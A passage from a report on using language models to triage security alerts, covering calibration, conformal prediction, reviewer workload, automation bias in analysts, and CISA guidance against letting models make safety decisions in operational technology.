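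Whether a system meets the 98% target also depends on the base rate. The published scores imply that about 60% of the test alerts were malicious and that the system closed about 4% of the malicious ones. If it closed the same shares of malicious and benign alerts in a SOC where 1% of alerts are malicious, more than 99.9% of the closed alerts would be benign, but the system would still dismiss about 4% of the attacks. A SOC with few attacks should therefore set a limit on the share of attacks closed instead of using the 98% target.

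### Do models know when they are wrong?

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy of group g − average confidence of group g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 100 with 60%, and 60 in each group are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

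In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), models wrote code and reported their confidence that it was secure. The expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Changing the temperature made almost no difference. With errors this large, a rule that skips review when the model reports high confidence would let a lot of insecure code through.

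*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If routing relied on a small model's confidence, this pattern would lead the model to keep some hard cases it should pass on and to pass on easy ones it could handle.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports much better calibration, with errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, when models estimated how often AI agents would succeed at tasks in three cybersecurity benchmarks. But those models were predicting other systems' success rates from results on similar tasks, which is easier than noticing a mistake in their own analysis of an alert.

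Abstention needs a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has an ECE of zero, but it gives the same score to right and wrong answers. CrowdStrike had a similar problem when it tried using an untrained model to judge confidence. The scores clustered around 0.73, no useful threshold reached the 98% target, and the system could not close any alerts.

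### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked threshold with one that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The basic version works as follows:

1. The team collects n past alerts with known labels that the model did not see in training.
2. For each alert, a program computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. Here α is the error rate the team accepts.
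4. For a new alert, it keeps every label whose score is within the limit.

With 999 past alerts and an α of 5%, the limit is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the program keeps every label with a probability of at least 20%. When the model gives a new alert 90% for "benign" and 10% for "malicious", only "benign" remains and the system can answer. At 70% and 30%, both labels remain, and the alert goes to a person.

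The set of remaining labels contains the correct one at least 95% of the time. The model doesn't have to be well calibrated, because a poor model leaves both labels more often. But the guarantee is an average over all alerts. If one alert in 500 is malicious, a system could miss every attack and still meet the guarantee. A team can fix this by computing a separate limit from malicious alerts only, which needs at least 19 known attacks for an allowed error rate (α) of 5% and 99 for an α of 1%.

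The guarantee also doesn't apply to the answered cases alone. If half of the alerts keep both labels, those sets always include the correct label, so all the errors fall in the other half. An overall error rate of 5% then means that up to 10% of the answered cases are wrong.

Most importantly, conformal prediction assumes that old and new alerts are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Ordinary change in a network can break this assumption, as the drop within one week at CrowdStrike suggests, and an adversary breaks it deliberately. If the system would miss 5% of past attacks, an intruder who finds one of them can use it every time, and the system may then miss all of that intruder's attacks.

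Updating the limit requires recent labels, but nobody checks the alerts the system closes. Random checks help only where errors are common. If the system closes 9,000 alerts and two of them are attacks, a random sample of 100 has only about a 2% chance of including either one. A team can learn more by regularly running simulated attacks and counting how many the system closes.

### The reviewer's time

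Abstention is safe only if someone has time to review the cases the system leaves undecided. If a system sends 10% of 10,000 daily alerts to analysts who review 12 an hour, the reviews take about 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour days. Khanna and colleagues put the time at about an hour per alert, which would require 125 analysts working eight hours each. A team should therefore set its abstention rate according to the number of reviews it can do. Five analysts working eight hours at 12 alerts an hour can review 480 alerts, so the system can abstain on at most 4.8%. A model that returns "uncertain" for every harmless case, as GPT-5-mini did in the Oslo experiment, would exceed this limit.

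Reviewers also make mistakes. If a system passes on 95% of attacks and analysts recognise 90% of those, the combined recall is 85.5%.

### What happens when analysts see the AI's verdict

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured both missed malicious emails and false alarms in a trial of Microsoft's own product. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts working without the agent found 79% of the malicious emails, but only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious.

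The agent had judged all the emails in the collection correctly, so Bono replaced some of its verdicts and explanations with wrong ones. This made it possible to see whether analysts would notice:

| Email and the agent's verdict | Wrong answers without the agent | Wrong answers when analysts saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 35% | 14% |
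| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 17% | 46% |

The agent's verdicts made analysts better at recognising harmless emails, but much worse at catching attacks that the agent had cleared. The differences in the other two rows could easily be due to chance. If the agent misses 20% of malicious emails, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.35 between its misses and the analysts' misses. The agent's wrong verdicts caused this correlation, since analysts working without the agent found the emails it missed no harder than other malicious ones.

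Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent clears, so nobody reviews them. In that arrangement, if the agent made no mistakes, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without the agent. When the agent was less accurate and there were more malicious emails, they found 3.1 times as many. Most of the gain came from the shorter queue.

Bono's own figures suggest that reviewing the emails an agent has cleared offers more protection than he claims. He argues that it offers little because analysts usually agree with the agent. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, analysts who review only flagged emails find about 70% of the malicious ones. If they also reviewed the cleared emails, they would find about 81%, because they still notice 54% of the malicious emails that the agent wrongly cleared. Hiding the agent's verdict during this second review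 might raise the total to 87%, although people may pay less attention in a queue that contains few attacks. Whether the extra review is worth the time depends on how much harm one missed email could do.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues also report large improvements in speed and accuracy on four security tasks in an earlier Microsoft trial. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security* puts the gains for experienced analysts at 22% in speed and 7% in accuracy.

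### Trust in confident answers and silence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it in fields from aviation to medical diagnosis. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and the effect was weaker when experts worked on their usual tasks. But Bono's analysts were professionals doing familiar work, and they still missed far more attacks after a false all-clear. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed ranked overreliance as a bigger concern than invented facts.

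A model's tone also affects how much people trust its answers. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh et al. (2025) asked 58 non-experts to look for phishing emails or network intrusions, with help from Llama 2 7B or GPT-4 either at the start or at the end. The help improved their results overall, but they accepted definite-sounding answers more readily, whether or not the answers were correct. An overconfident model can therefore mislead the human reviewer as well as the program that decides which cases need review.

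This influence also makes it harder to measure a model's accuracy in daily use. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, warns that the analysts were not independent judges of its accuracy because its reasoning had influenced them. High agreement between analysts and a model may only show that the analysts follow it. A more useful check is to have other analysts judge a sample of the same alerts without seeing the model's answer.

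Even an abstention can influence the reviewer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians patient cases with up to three possible causes of breathing failure. On the predictions that were mostly wrong, they compared three conditions:

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
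|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI left the decision to them | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstention removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. When the AI abstained on a disease, some clinicians may have assumed the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that abstention did not mean this. The increase in missed treatments was much smaller among clinicians who had used such tools before, but the study was too small to establish that difference.

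This evidence includes no comparable result for security analysts, but the same misunderstanding could arise if a model labels two parts of an incident and leaves a third blank. A ticket should state what the system could not assess and why, such as "login history unavailable", so that the analyst knows what to check.

### Where a model should not decide

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as pumps in a water plant or switches in a power grid. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough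 for critical decisions and can give operators plausible but false information.

The guidance doesn't rule out language models altogether, but describes them as typically working in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machines. Operators should send data out of the plant without giving the AI system permanent access to it, and limit AI control of equipment unless a person is involved. They should also set performance limits below which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. This fallback works only if staff keep their manual skills, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode them.

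CISA and its partners expect human oversight to catch errors, but Bono's results suggest that oversight works less well when the AI reports that nothing is wrong. The agencies suggest checking the AI against other evidence, such as separate sensors or an operator's own senses, which would not be subject to the same errors. They also advise operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real problems.

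The guidance is voluntary, and "safety" in it refers to the physical safety of people and property, so it doesn't forbid a SOC from using a model to sort alerts. But disconnecting a controller in a plant could stop a pump or disable an alarm, whereas disconnecting an infected office laptop interrupts one person's work. A SOC that protects both offices and plants should therefore keep the model from disconnecting plant equipment and leave that decision to someone who knows what the equipment does.
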